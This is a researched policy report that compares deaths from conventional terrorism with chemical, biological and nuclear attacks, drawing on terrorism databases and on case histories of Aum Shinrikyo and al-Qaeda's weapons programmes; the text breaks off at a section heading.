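# Conventional weapons compared with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as sources of mass-casualty terrorism risk

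## What is being compared, and how is the risk measured?

Mass-casualty terrorism is violence by non-state actors that kills or injures many people in one attack. Nearly all of it has involved guns or explosives. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons account for a very small share of the deaths. Governments have nonetheless created treaties, agencies and criminal laws specifically for them, and AI developers now test whether their models could help someone make one.

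Researchers disagree about whether that attention is in the right place. Some argue that effort should follow the weapons that terrorists actually use. Others argue that, in the worst case, a single nuclear explosion or epidemic could kill more people than decades of shootings and bombings, and that the absence of such an attack so far proves little. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, partly agree with both sides. They say that no non-state actor has ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and they complain of "over-magnification" of the threat, but they also warn that new technology could change the threat dramatically.

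Much of this quarrel is about facts. A surprising amount of it is about words.

### Terrorism and mass casualties

Many of the numbers in this field come from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a University of Maryland record of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. According to START, the research consortium that maintains it, the original collectors defined terrorism as the threat or use of illegal force by a non-state actor, in pursuit of a political, economic, religious or social goal, through means such as fear and coercion. This definition excludes attacks by states, so Iraq's 1988 chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja is not terrorism under it.

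British law defines terrorism differently. Jonathan Hall (2025) sets out the law's three tests in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*. The act must be serious enough, such as serious violence or a serious risk to public health. It must also aim to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public, and it must advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Parliament left out "social" causes, which the GTD's definition includes, because they were too close to ordinary crime.

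Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, was writing about Axel Rudakubana, who committed the Southport murders of July 2024. The judge sentenced Rudakubana to 52 years and found the crimes as serious as terrorist murders. They still did not meet the third test, because prosecutors had no evidence of a cause. Hall would keep the definition and have the government consider a new offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist purpose. The case complicates a comparison of weapons, because a count of terrorism alone will miss attackers who do the same harm with the same weapon but have no cause. Such a count probably understates the risk from conventional weapons.

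START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) handles the disagreement by favoring inclusion and letting users filter out cases that don't fit their own definition. It also warns that the GTD's figures are not directly comparable with those of other datasets.

"Mass casualty" has no agreed threshold either. Researchers choose different numbers, and AI laws have begun to set their own. Casualties include the injured as well as the dead, so researchers must also decide which to count. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella. The attack killed nobody, but it made 751 people ill, which makes it one of the larger terrorist attacks in American history by number of injuries.

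### The weapons, and the trouble with "mass destruction"

A conventional weapon harms by impact, blast or fire. Examples include guns, bombs and mortars (short-barrelled weapons that fire explosive shells in a high arc). An airliner that hijackers fly into a building also counts, because it kills by impact and fire.

Among CBRN weapons, a chemical weapon uses a toxic compound to harm living tissue, and a biological weapon spreads microorganisms that cause disease. A radiological weapon exposes people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon produces blast, heat and radiation through a nuclear reaction. Toxins such as ricin fall between the chemical and biological categories because living things produce them, but they cannot infect people or spread from person to person.

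Ackerman and Jacome also distinguish a harmful substance from a weapon, which requires a means of delivery as well. The number of people harmed depends almost wholly on how well the delivery works. The distinction matters more for terrorists than for armies, because states that produce such substances almost always develop delivery too, while a terrorist group that has obtained a dangerous pathogen may still be a long way from a weapon.

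The two groups overlap where attackers have combined a toxic chemical with a bomb. In 2017 START gave these attacks their own subtype under chemical weapons, and it advises anyone counting attacks with explosives to check that subtype too.

The older name for the CBRN group is "weapons of mass destruction", or WMD. A United Nations commission defined the term in 1948 as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable effect. In *Farewell to WMD*, Christian Enemark (2011) concludes that policymakers and scholars should drop the term because the weapons it covers have so little in common. In Enemark's view, nuclear weapons are arguably the only ones certain to cause destruction on a massive scale. A biological weapon might do so, but mass casualties are the least likely outcome of a biological attack. Chemical weapons are closer to conventional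 ones. Gas caused less than one per cent of battle deaths in the First World War, whereas a single night of firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945.

Wartime figures are only a loose guide to terrorism, because armies and terrorist groups have different means, and soldiers and civilians have different protection. But they do show that the term "weapons of mass destruction" does not refer to the weapons that have caused the most destruction.

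American criminal law applies the label more broadly. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* counts any "destructive device" as a weapon of mass destruction, including ordinary bombs and grenades. Prosecutors used the provision against Timothy McVeigh for the 1995 truck bombing in Oklahoma City and, as Enemark notes, have since brought similar charges over pipe bombs. In December 2025, the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) applied the label to an illicit drug. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* warns that extending it to other synthetic drugs could weaken controls on CBRN weapons themselves. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, a survey by Seth Carus found more than 40 definitions of the term, including 20 adopted by the US government.

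The definition of a weapon of mass destruction can decide whether a forecast was right. In December 2008, a commission mandated by the US Congress judged it more likely than not that someone would use such a weapon in a terrorist attack by the end of 2013. Under Ackerman and Jacome's strict reading of the term, nobody unequivocally did. Under the wording of Title 18, the forecast came true in April 2013, when two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon and prosecutors charged the survivor with using a weapon of mass destruction.

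The term does have its uses. It appears in arms-control treaties, which few governments would want to reopen just to change the wording, and the CBRN arsenals of states share some practical features, such as the need for protective clothing and decontamination. Ackerman and Jacome would reserve the term for CBRN weapons that would do more harm than all but the largest conventional attacks, so that only nuclear weapons clearly qualify. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it doesn't help in comparing the two groups because it builds part of the answer into the definition. No conventional attack can qualify, however many people it kills. Sorting weapons by how they do harm makes it possible to compare the amount of harm without assuming the result.

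### Two meanings of "emerging technology"

A similar muddle surrounds new technology, because the phrase covers two separate worries.

One concern is that new tools will open new routes to CBRN weapons. A 2025 RAND study lists five hard national security problems that advanced AI poses, one of which is non-experts gaining the ability to develop weapons of mass destruction (cited in Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*).

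The other is that new tools will deliver conventional force in new ways. Drones are the clearest example. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread from conflict zones so far. Whether the cartels' attacks count as terrorism depends on whose definition is used. Hall explains that the British definition excludes extortion rackets because it requires a cause, whereas the United States has designated 15 Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, by Brookings' count.

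War on the Rocks argues that neither "WMD" nor "CBRN" seems able to accommodate the risks of emerging technology. That may be true of some technologies (a cyberattack fits neither the conventional nor the CBRN group), but it matters less for drones, because the victims of a bomb delivered by drone still count as victims of a conventional weapon. Easier access to CBRN weapons raises the CBRN risk, while better drones raise the conventional risk, so the comparison has to treat the two separately. A general statement that "technology is making terrorism more dangerous" doesn't show which risk has grown relative to the other.

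### Measuring the risk

Ackerman and Jacome report that experts believe making the material for a nuclear bomb from scratch is "too complex, costly, and detectable" for any terrorist organisation known today. Complexity, cost and detectability are roughly the three measures on which conventional weapons differ most from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

*Access* is whether a would-be attacker can get the materials and equipment, and has the skill to use them. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. *Cost* includes time and people as well as money. *Detectability* is how likely the authorities are to notice the preparations before the attack. The three are often linked, since scarce materials tend to cost more and searching for them tends to attract attention. The link doesn't always hold, and a cheap weapon may still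 be conspicuous to prepare.

All three describe the attacker's difficulties and leave out how many people the attack would hurt. For that, analysts commonly divide risk into threat (how likely someone is to try), vulnerability (how likely the attempt is to get through) and consequence (how much harm follows if it does). Kempkey and colleagues use a version of the same idea that takes the form of a multiplication:

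**expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

Two imaginary weapons show how it works. The numbers are invented and describe no real weapon.

| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 0.1 (one every ten years) |
| Chance of success | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths per success | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 500 | 1,000 |

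Weapon A is tried more often and succeeds more often than Weapon B, but does less harm per success. It kills about 500 people every year, and everyone knows it is dangerous. Weapon B succeeds on average only once in a thousand years, yet its expected harm is twice as high. All of that harm comes from one rare event, which is an extreme case of what statisticians call a heavy tail.

Real weapons show a similar reversal. Ackerman and Jacome draw on a University of Maryland database of more than 500 cases, up to 2016, in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use CBRN weapons. Chemical weapons figure in 400 of these cases and nuclear weapons in 18, although nuclear weapons can be far more destructive. The materials that make a nuclear weapon so destructive are rare and closely guarded by states, so few groups try to get one and fewer make progress. Guns are common partly because each one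 can do only limited harm. This link between a weapon's destructive power and the difficulty of obtaining it depends on present technology, and would no longer hold if a new tool made a very destructive weapon easy to obtain.

The yardsticks affect the first two terms of the formula. Poor access and high cost discourage attempts and cause many of those that go ahead to fail. Detection stops attempts before they succeed, and fear of it may deter some people from trying.

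"Success" can mean that the weapon worked at all or that it killed on the scale the attacker wanted, and the estimate of harm has to match the meaning the analyst picks. The salad-bar attack succeeded in the first sense. An analyst who counts it as a success and then multiplies the success rate by the death toll of an imagined epidemic will greatly overestimate the risk. Harm also needs a unit. A radiological attack might kill few people but close part of a city, so it would rank low by deaths and much higher by disruption.

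For the most destructive weapons, the harm figure usually comes from a model because there are few or no cases to count. Enemark criticizes an influential 1993 comparison by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded that biological weapons could in principle kill more people per pound than nuclear weapons. The office said its estimates rested on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", and Enemark complains that later writers typically leave out this caveat. Kempkey and colleagues are more careful, putting no numbers into the formula and judging only which way each term is likely to move. They also warn that a "highly likely" increase need not be a large one.

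The caution makes sense, because the expected deaths from a weapon like B depend on a probability that nobody can observe. If its chance of success is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, expected deaths fall from 1,000 a year to 100, and weapon A becomes the greater risk by a factor of five. Yet the historical record would probably look the same in both cases. The probability that fifty years pass without a successful attack is about 95 per cent with a 1-in-100 chance and about 99.5 per cent with a 1-in-1,000 chance.

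## How many people has each kind of weapon killed?

Terrorists have killed hundreds of times as many people with guns and explosives as with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ratio depends on the database and on what counts as terrorism, but the gap is large in every count below. The gap in injuries is smaller, largely because of the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

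### Fifty years of attacks

The broadest count is in *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021), which sorts 168,003 GTD attacks from 1970 to 2019 by weapon, excluding cases that might not have been terrorism. Attackers used explosives in 48.78 per cent of these attacks, firearms in 26.77 per cent and CBRN weapons in about 0.2 per cent.

Altogether the attacks killed 339,435 people and injured 496,225. Chemical weapons make up most of the small CBRN group. Using the same database and years, Tin and Ciottone (2022), in *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events*, counted 292 chemical attacks, which killed 284 people and injured 13,267.

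| | Share of attacks | Share of deaths | Share of injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and firearms | 75.6% | 67.1% | 79.3% |
| Chemical weapons | 0.17% | 0.08% | 2.7% |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 32.8% | 18.0% |

Explosives and firearms therefore killed about 228,000 people, some 800 for every death in a chemical attack. The large "everything else" row consists mostly of fire, knives, vehicles and attacks for which the GTD lists the weapon as unknown. It also includes a small number of biological and radiological attacks, but they do not account for its size.

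Chemical attacks have also killed fewer people per attack, about one on average, compared with 2.14 for terrorist attacks in general. Even that average may overstate how many people the chemicals killed, because when attackers use an explosive device to spread a chemical, the explosion may cause the deaths. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers did this in about a fifth of the GTD's chemical incidents. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the network that set off chlorine bombs in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, recalled that people were dying in the blast but "nobody is dying from chlorine" (quoted by Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel, 2026).

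The GTD may miss some CBRN incidents. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 565 events between 1990 and 2020, more than the GTD has for the full half-century. That would still be only about one for every 300 of the 168,003 attacks.

### One attack and the average

Chemical weapons look far worse when measured by injuries. Tin and colleagues report a mean of 49.62 people injured per chemical attack, compared with 3.22 for all terrorist attacks, and they stress that CBRN weapons could cause mass casualties. But the mean doesn't describe an ordinary chemical attack well.

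In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people. Shin, Hertelendy and colleagues (2023), in *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*, give the number of injured in the GTD as 5,500. That is 41 per cent of all the injuries that Tin and Ciottone count in fifty years of chemical terrorism. Taking Tokyo out changes the average as follows:

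- with Tokyo, 13,267 injuries ÷ 292 attacks = 45.4 per attack
- without Tokyo, 7,767 injuries ÷ 291 attacks = 26.7 per attack

(The 45.4 is a little below the published 49.62, probably because the earlier study averaged only over attacks with a known number of injuries.)

The Tokyo attack, one of 292, raises the mean number of injuries by 70 per cent. A few other large attacks account for much of the rest. Castro-Delgado and colleagues list the highest injury count for each type of chemical. After Tokyo, the largest of these are 1,500 in a tear gas attack, 671 in an attack with a chemical they could not classify, and 301 in a poisoning. If all three are among Tin and Ciottone's 292, removing them as well lowers the mean to about 18. For every type of chemical on the list, the most common number of injuries is zero.

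The category is also broader than the phrase "chemical weapon" suggests. Tin and Ciottone found 52 attacks with acid, the most common agent, 27 with tear gas, and two with sarin.

There is a good case for leaving Tokyo in. The attack happened, and when the worst events do much of the harm, deleting the worst one discards the most important information in the record. Shin and colleagues make roughly this point about East Asia, where bombings outnumber chemical attacks by eighteen to one but the three attacks with the most casualties were all chemical. Tokyo can help a hospital decide how many patients it might one day have to treat, but the many attacks that hurt nobody are a better guide to what a chemical attack usually does, and neither is a reason to expect the next one to injure about fifty people.

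The same problem affects the mean of 28.75 injuries per attack that Tin and colleagues report for biological weapons. The Oregon salad-bar attack made 751 people ill, which would give a group of 26 attacks roughly that average even if the other 25 harmed nobody.

Injury counts are also weak because the GTD does not grade injuries by severity. It counts a commuter with sore eyes the same as one with lasting brain damage. Death counts are a cruder measure of harm, but they are easier to compare.

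### Guns against bombs

The fifty-year shares combine deaths from explosives and firearms, which hides a large difference between them. *Use of Firearms in Terrorist Attacks* (2017), a research letter by the surgeon Robert Tessler and colleagues, separates the two for the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. According to UW Medicine's *Firearms are most lethal weapons in U.S. terrorist attacks*, it covers 2,817 attacks from the GTD between 2002 and 2016. Attackers used explosives in 49 per cent of them, incendiary devices in 36 per cent and firearms in 9.2 per cent, but firearms accounted for 566 of the 1,031 deaths, or 54.9 per cent.

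Those figures imply about 259 gun attacks, which averaged 2.2 deaths. All other attacks averaged 0.18 deaths, so the ratio is about 12 to 1. This ratio is crude because some attackers used more than one kind of weapon.

American attackers used firearms in 20.4 per cent of 329 attacks, the highest proportion of any country with at least ten attacks. That is about 2.6 times the rate in the other countries combined.

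The 12-to-1 ratio between guns and bombs partly reflects attackers' aims, which affect their choice of weapon, so it doesn't show that a gun is twelve times as deadly as a bomb in the same hands. START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal than other types* points out that people who use arson or explosives may intend only to damage property. Someone who burns down an empty office at night adds an incendiary attack to the data but no deaths, and few people would use a rifle just to damage property.

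The choice of years matters even more. The study begins in 2002, so it excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. If it had begun a year earlier, firearms would have accounted for about 14 per cent of the deaths instead of 55 per cent. START (2015) found that the September 11 attacks and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, neither of which was a shooting, caused 90 per cent of all deaths from terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2014.

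Tessler called the research exploratory, which seems right. Attacks with guns killed more often in the countries and years it covered, but the research can't show which conventional weapon will cause the most deaths over a longer period, because one or two attacks can reverse the order.

### The largest attacks and the latest figures

The table gives the tolls of some well-known attacks and is not a ranking. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents* gives the figure for Mumbai, and Bergen gives those for Orlando, New Orleans, Tokyo and the anthrax letters. The tolls for Israel, Burkina Faso and Bondi Beach come from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a think tank in Sydney.

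| Attack | Weapon class | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Hijacked airliners | Nearly 3,000 |
| Israel, 7 October 2023 | Mainly firearms and explosives | 1,150 |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Firearms and explosives | 172 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Explosives | 168 |
| Burkina Faso, 9 October 2025 | Armed assault | 120 |
| Orlando, 2016 | Firearms | 49 |
| Bondi Beach, Sydney, 2025 | Firearms | 15 |
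| New Orleans, 2025 | Vehicle | 14 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Chemical | 13 |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Biological | 5 |

The attack that Hamas led on 7 October 2023 killed about four times as many people in a day as chemical terrorism had killed in fifty years. Bergen compares two smaller attacks, the anthrax letters and the attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The FBI concluded that the letters were the work of Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government with access to highly secure laboratories. Omar Mateen, who attacked the nightclub, had no training from any terrorist group, but he killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did. Two cases prove little by themselves, but the fifty-year averages show the same pattern.

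The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025. Deaths fell by 28 per cent from 7,714 the year before, to the lowest level in the institute's series, which begins in 2007. The peak was 10,882 in 2015. The total rose to 8,654 in 2023, and the 7 October attack accounted for 13 per cent of those deaths. The institute uses a commercial database called TerrorismTracker, so its totals are not a direct continuation of the GTD's.

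Its descriptions of the twenty deadliest attacks of 2025 mention gunmen, a car bomb, machetes and fire, but no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those twenty attacks were less than one per cent of the year's terrorist attacks but killed 1,284 people, 23 per cent of the year's deaths from terrorism. Deaths from conventional terrorism therefore have a heavy tail too, even in a year without an attack on the scale of 7 October.

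Guns may now matter more than the fifty-year shares suggest. The institute classes 78 per cent of Islamic State's attacks in 2025 as armed attacks and only about 16 per cent as bombings. For Jamaat Nusrat al-Islam wal Muslimeen (JNIM), the al-Qaeda affiliate that was the year's second-deadliest group, armed assaults made up 76 per cent. The institute's categories don't match the GTD's, and they include some attacks with blades. Geography probably also explains part of the difference. More than half of the year's deaths were in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, where both groups send fighters to attack villages and army posts.

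Terrorism deaths in Western countries rose from 15 to 57 in a year, which the institute reports as a 280 per cent increase. The shooting at Bondi Beach and the truck attack in New Orleans caused about half of the 57 deaths, so the increase is weak evidence of a trend.

Chemical terrorism appears to have become rarer. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that it rose to 32 incidents in 2016, then fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. They could not explain the fall. Almost half the incidents they found in the Middle East and North Africa were in 2016 and 2017, when Islamic State was fighting to hold its territory in Iraq and Syria, so the loss of that territory is one plausible reason.

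### What the counts leave out

The largest omission is war, because the GTD includes only acts that fall outside legitimate warfare. Analysts cannot always separate terrorism from warfare, since about 99 per cent of the deaths from terrorism in 2025 were in countries affected by conflict. Half of the twenty deadliest attacks that year struck soldiers or military positions. In Burkina Faso, 643 of the 846 dead were police or soldiers. Classifying raids on army bases as civil war would remove hundreds of deaths from the year's total, nearly all of them caused by conventional weapons.

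According to Bergen's figures, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. That is more than half the number of terrorism deaths the GTD records worldwide over fifty years, although the two counts overlap because many of the civilians died in terrorist bombings. The United States invaded partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda.

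Counts of terrorism deaths also exclude some attacks because of their motive. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people. *New research on guns, terrorism finds troubling implications for U.S* (2017), from the Harborview Injury Prevention and Research Center, where Tessler worked, explains that Tessler's study left out shootings with an unknown motive, such as the one in Las Vegas. Bergen calls Orlando the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 2001, which is true only because Las Vegas is not counted as terrorism. Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism* (2023) adds that the GTD excludes most American school shootings, along with violence for profit and personal disputes. The problem may be growing, as the Institute for Economics & Peace could not tie 40 per cent of Western attacks in 2025 to any group or ideology, partly for lack of information.

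Many deaths go unrecorded or are recorded on poor evidence. Researchers build the GTD from news reports, and Shin and colleagues warn that much of the world lacks the means to detect, investigate and report attacks properly. In the 2025 list, for example, the toll of 63 for an attack on the Somali town of Mahaas is a claim by al-Shabaab, the group that carried it out. After gunmen rounded up about a hundred villagers in north-eastern Nigeria, searchers found 57 bodies. That is the official count, although 70 people were still missing.

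Better reporting would probably widen the gap between deaths from conventional weapons and deaths from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because a massacre in a remote village is easier to miss than a nerve agent attack in a capital city.

Foiled plots could have the opposite effect. The GTD omits plots that the police stop before the attackers set out, so if the police catch a larger share of CBRN plots than of conventional ones, the record understates how often people attempt CBRN attacks. The authorities foiled 68 per cent of terrorist plots involving only adults from 2022 to 2025, according to the institute's figures.

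START ran the Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) project alongside the GTD, but the project lost its funding. Its database covered planned and completed attacks in the United States, including foiled plots, attacks with unclear motives, school shootings and hate crimes. Unlike a list of completed attacks, it can show how often attacks with each type of weapon succeed. START's *T2V Weapon Brief*, which covers January 2023 to July 2024, gives a success rate of 49.2 per cent for attacks with sharp objects and 26.1 per cent for those with explosives.

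In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled nearly $20 million for 24 violence-prevention projects, including T2V, according to the University of Maryland's student newspaper, The Diamondback (2025). In a statement in HSToday's *T2V Terrorism and Targeted Violence Project Terminated* (2025), the project said the Department of Homeland Security had ended it. Accounts that say the GTD was cancelled confuse T2V with the GTD, which is a separate database.

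The cuts still put the GTD at risk because they reduced funding for START, the consortium that maintains it. In START's *Letter from the Director*, Amy Pate wrote that the terminated grants came to about 40 per cent of the consortium's annual budget, and that it was considering charging subscribers for data it had always provided for free. The GTD remained available and was the consortium's most-accessed dataset that year (START, 2025).

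The more immediate problem is that the data are out of date. In August 2026, the GTD figures on Our World in Data still ended in 2021, with the next update due in September. The series shows what share of attacks involved guns, bombs or chemicals up to that point, but has no comparable figures for later years, which include the 7 October attack.

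## What happened when well-resourced attackers tried chemical and biological weapons?

Three organisations with money, members and time made serious attempts at chemical or biological terrorism: Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda, and Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. None of them killed nearly as many people with these weapons as the largest conventional attacks have. The GTD's many acid and tear gas attacks don't show what such groups could do, so the low overall death toll from chemical and biological terrorism would mean little without these three cases. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a different sort of case because they were apparently the work of a single insider.

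### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, took the name Shoko Asahara and predicted an apocalypse. At first he told his followers that they could avert it, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the last change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Before the election, in November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping people leave the cult, along with his wife and baby son (The Japan Times, 2020).

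By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Followers had given it hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited heavily among science graduates and attracted about 300 scientists.

How much the cult spent on weapons is less clear. Bleek says only that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons programmes. The United Nations later valued the chemical weapons plant building and its contents at $30 million. One of Asahara's lieutenants wrote in his diary that the cult would pay up to $15 million for a nuclear device, but it never got one.

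Some of the cult's projects were fanciful. Members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. It also bought a military helicopter and equipment for making its own assault rifles. Bleek describes the cult as impatient and dismissive of technical problems when buying equipment, and sees the same habits in its biological work.

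### Failure with biology, deaths from sarin

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed that work in *Aum Shinrikyo* by interviewing and writing to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned these people in detail about the biological programme, because it had hurt nobody. Bleek took part in the early stages of the same research, so the two accounts are not independent.

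The cult attempted at least nine biological attacks, according to a 1998 New York Times investigation cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. All of them failed, and the authorities did not notice the first ones. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published the Danzig research, describes one member's accident in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He fell into a vat of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

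The cult seriously tried to spread two biological agents, but Bleek thinks it most likely never had a harmful strain of either. Even with a harmful strain, an attack would probably have failed, because the cult faced several other obstacles.

Aum's biological work struggled partly because Seiichi Endo, who led it, had trained as a virologist, while the cult was working with bacteria. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that such work requires a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria. This tacit knowledge was much harder for Aum to acquire than buildings and equipment, which it could buy.

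The cult was also a bad place to do science. Senior members ran the weapons projects themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone organisation is poorly suited to the scientific judgement such a programme needs. Aum is therefore a doubtful model for other groups. A calmer group might do better with the same money, but it might also be less likely to want such weapons.

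Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Aum failed to kill anyone with biological weapons but succeeded with chemical ones. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Their targets were judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. The attack on the Tokyo subway followed in March 1995. Danzig concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, because making them is closer to what trained chemists already know.

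Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks killed 21 people by the usual count, after the group had worked on chemical and biological weapons for about five years. The gunman in Orlando killed more than twice as many in one night. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, takes the case as proof that weapons of mass destruction are within reach of non-state groups. That is true if the term covers any nerve agent, and nobody should dismiss the fact that a private group made one and killed people with it.

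Prosecutors indicted 192 people for the cult's crimes, and Japan hanged Asahara and twelve other senior members in July 2018. The successor groups still had about 1,650 followers in 2020.

### Twelve, thirteen or fourteen dead in Tokyo

Sources give three different death tolls for the subway attack and an even wider range of injury counts.

| Basis of the count | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Court papers (deaths) and fire department records (injuries) | 12 | More than 5,000 |
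| Public Security Intelligence Agency | 13 | More than 5,800 |
| National Police Agency survey, 2010 | 13 | 6,252 |
| Recent press reports | 14 | More than 6,000 |

The figure of 12 deaths comes from the charges against Asahara and his followers. UPI (2010) reported that a nationwide police survey had raised it to 13. The Japan Times says 13 victims had died by the end of 1996, so the survey corrected an old undercount rather than adding a new death. The fourteenth victim, Sachiko Asakawa, died in March 2020 at 56, after 25 years bedridden with severe brain damage. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* and Jiji Press (2026), in *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, both include her. Many researchers still use 13, probably because they rely on databases and studies that predate her death.

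The injury figures differ because each body used a different definition. The fire department counted people it took to hospital. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* counts victims who received payments under a compensation law, while the police tried to find everyone who had been injured to any degree. Two correct injury totals for the same attack can therefore differ by more than a thousand, though this has little effect on the comparison with guns and bombs.

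### Al-Qaeda's separate projects

George Tenet, a former CIA director, suggested that the Tokyo attack drew al-Qaeda's attention to such weapons. The group's nuclear interest began earlier, since it had tried to buy uranium through contacts in Sudan more than a year before the attack. American alarm may also have contributed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague that the group had noticed the power of biological weapons only after Americans repeatedly expressed concern that they were cheap and easy to make. Asahara had heard similar warnings and concluded that they were a trick.

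According to Dass, in *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, al-Qaeda ran three separate efforts. Bin Laden oversaw the nuclear and radiological work, and Zawahiri oversaw the anthrax work. Training camps in Afghanistan experimented with crude poisons largely on their own and consulted the leadership only when a plot was well advanced. The best-known camp had four or five trainees at a time, and the poisons project had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

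Some writers have dismissed the whole programme as amateurish, partly because of that tiny sum. Harmouch (2025) takes the opposite view in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, quoting Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the subject and called the programme methodical and professional. Both descriptions may be fair, because they probably apply to different parts of the programme. The small budget was for the poisons project, whereas the uranium deal alone involved $1.5 million.

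Harmouch and Dass also disagree about the outcome of the uranium deal. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda paid the $1.5 million and that a test in Cyprus showed the uranium was genuine. Dass, relying on the testimony of a founding member of al-Qaeda, says the outcome is unknown. German police arrested bin Laden's chief buyer of nuclear material in 1998, while he was trying to get enriched uranium. A Pakistani nuclear scientist who met bin Laden in 2001 later said that al-Qaeda's material could not produce a nuclear explosion. According to Dass, al-Qaeda's nuclear work never got beyond attempted purchases.

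The disagreement over anthrax matters more because it affects how close the group came. Harmouch says that two recruits, the Pakistani microbiologist Rauf Ahmed and the Malaysian army captain Yazid Sufaat, set up a laboratory and obtained strains of anthrax, and that only the American invasion of Afghanistan stopped them. Dass says Ahmed failed to obtain anthrax and left behind only a crude design for a laboratory. Sufaat then took over, but he had not developed a dangerous strain when the invasion began in October 2001. He later tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the person he asked for help at a microbiology institute refused. The police arrested Sufaat soon afterwards.

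Dass describes each man's work in more detail, which makes the more modest version easier to believe. It is still hard to be sure, because the evidence comes largely from captured documents, interrogations and former members.

Al-Qaeda had reasons to exaggerate its weapons programme. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that the group had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but nobody has found evidence that it had a nuclear weapon. Aimen Dean, who worked on the programme and became an agent for the British security service MI5, said al-Qaeda had deliberately spread a rumour that it owned nuclear warheads.

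Western governments exaggerated too, or at least made mistakes. Harmouch's list of later plots includes the cases of José Padilla, whom American agents arrested in 2002 over an alleged plan for a radiological bomb, and Kamel Bourgass, whom British police linked to a ricin plot. By the time Padilla came to trial, prosecutors had dropped the radiological allegation. In the British case, a government scientist testified that the suspects had never possessed ricin, and the jury convicted only Bourgass, of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. These cases show that people connected or allegedly connected to al-Qaeda were interested in such weapons, but they are poor evidence that anyone was close to having one.

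### Chlorine bombs and a state that taxed millions

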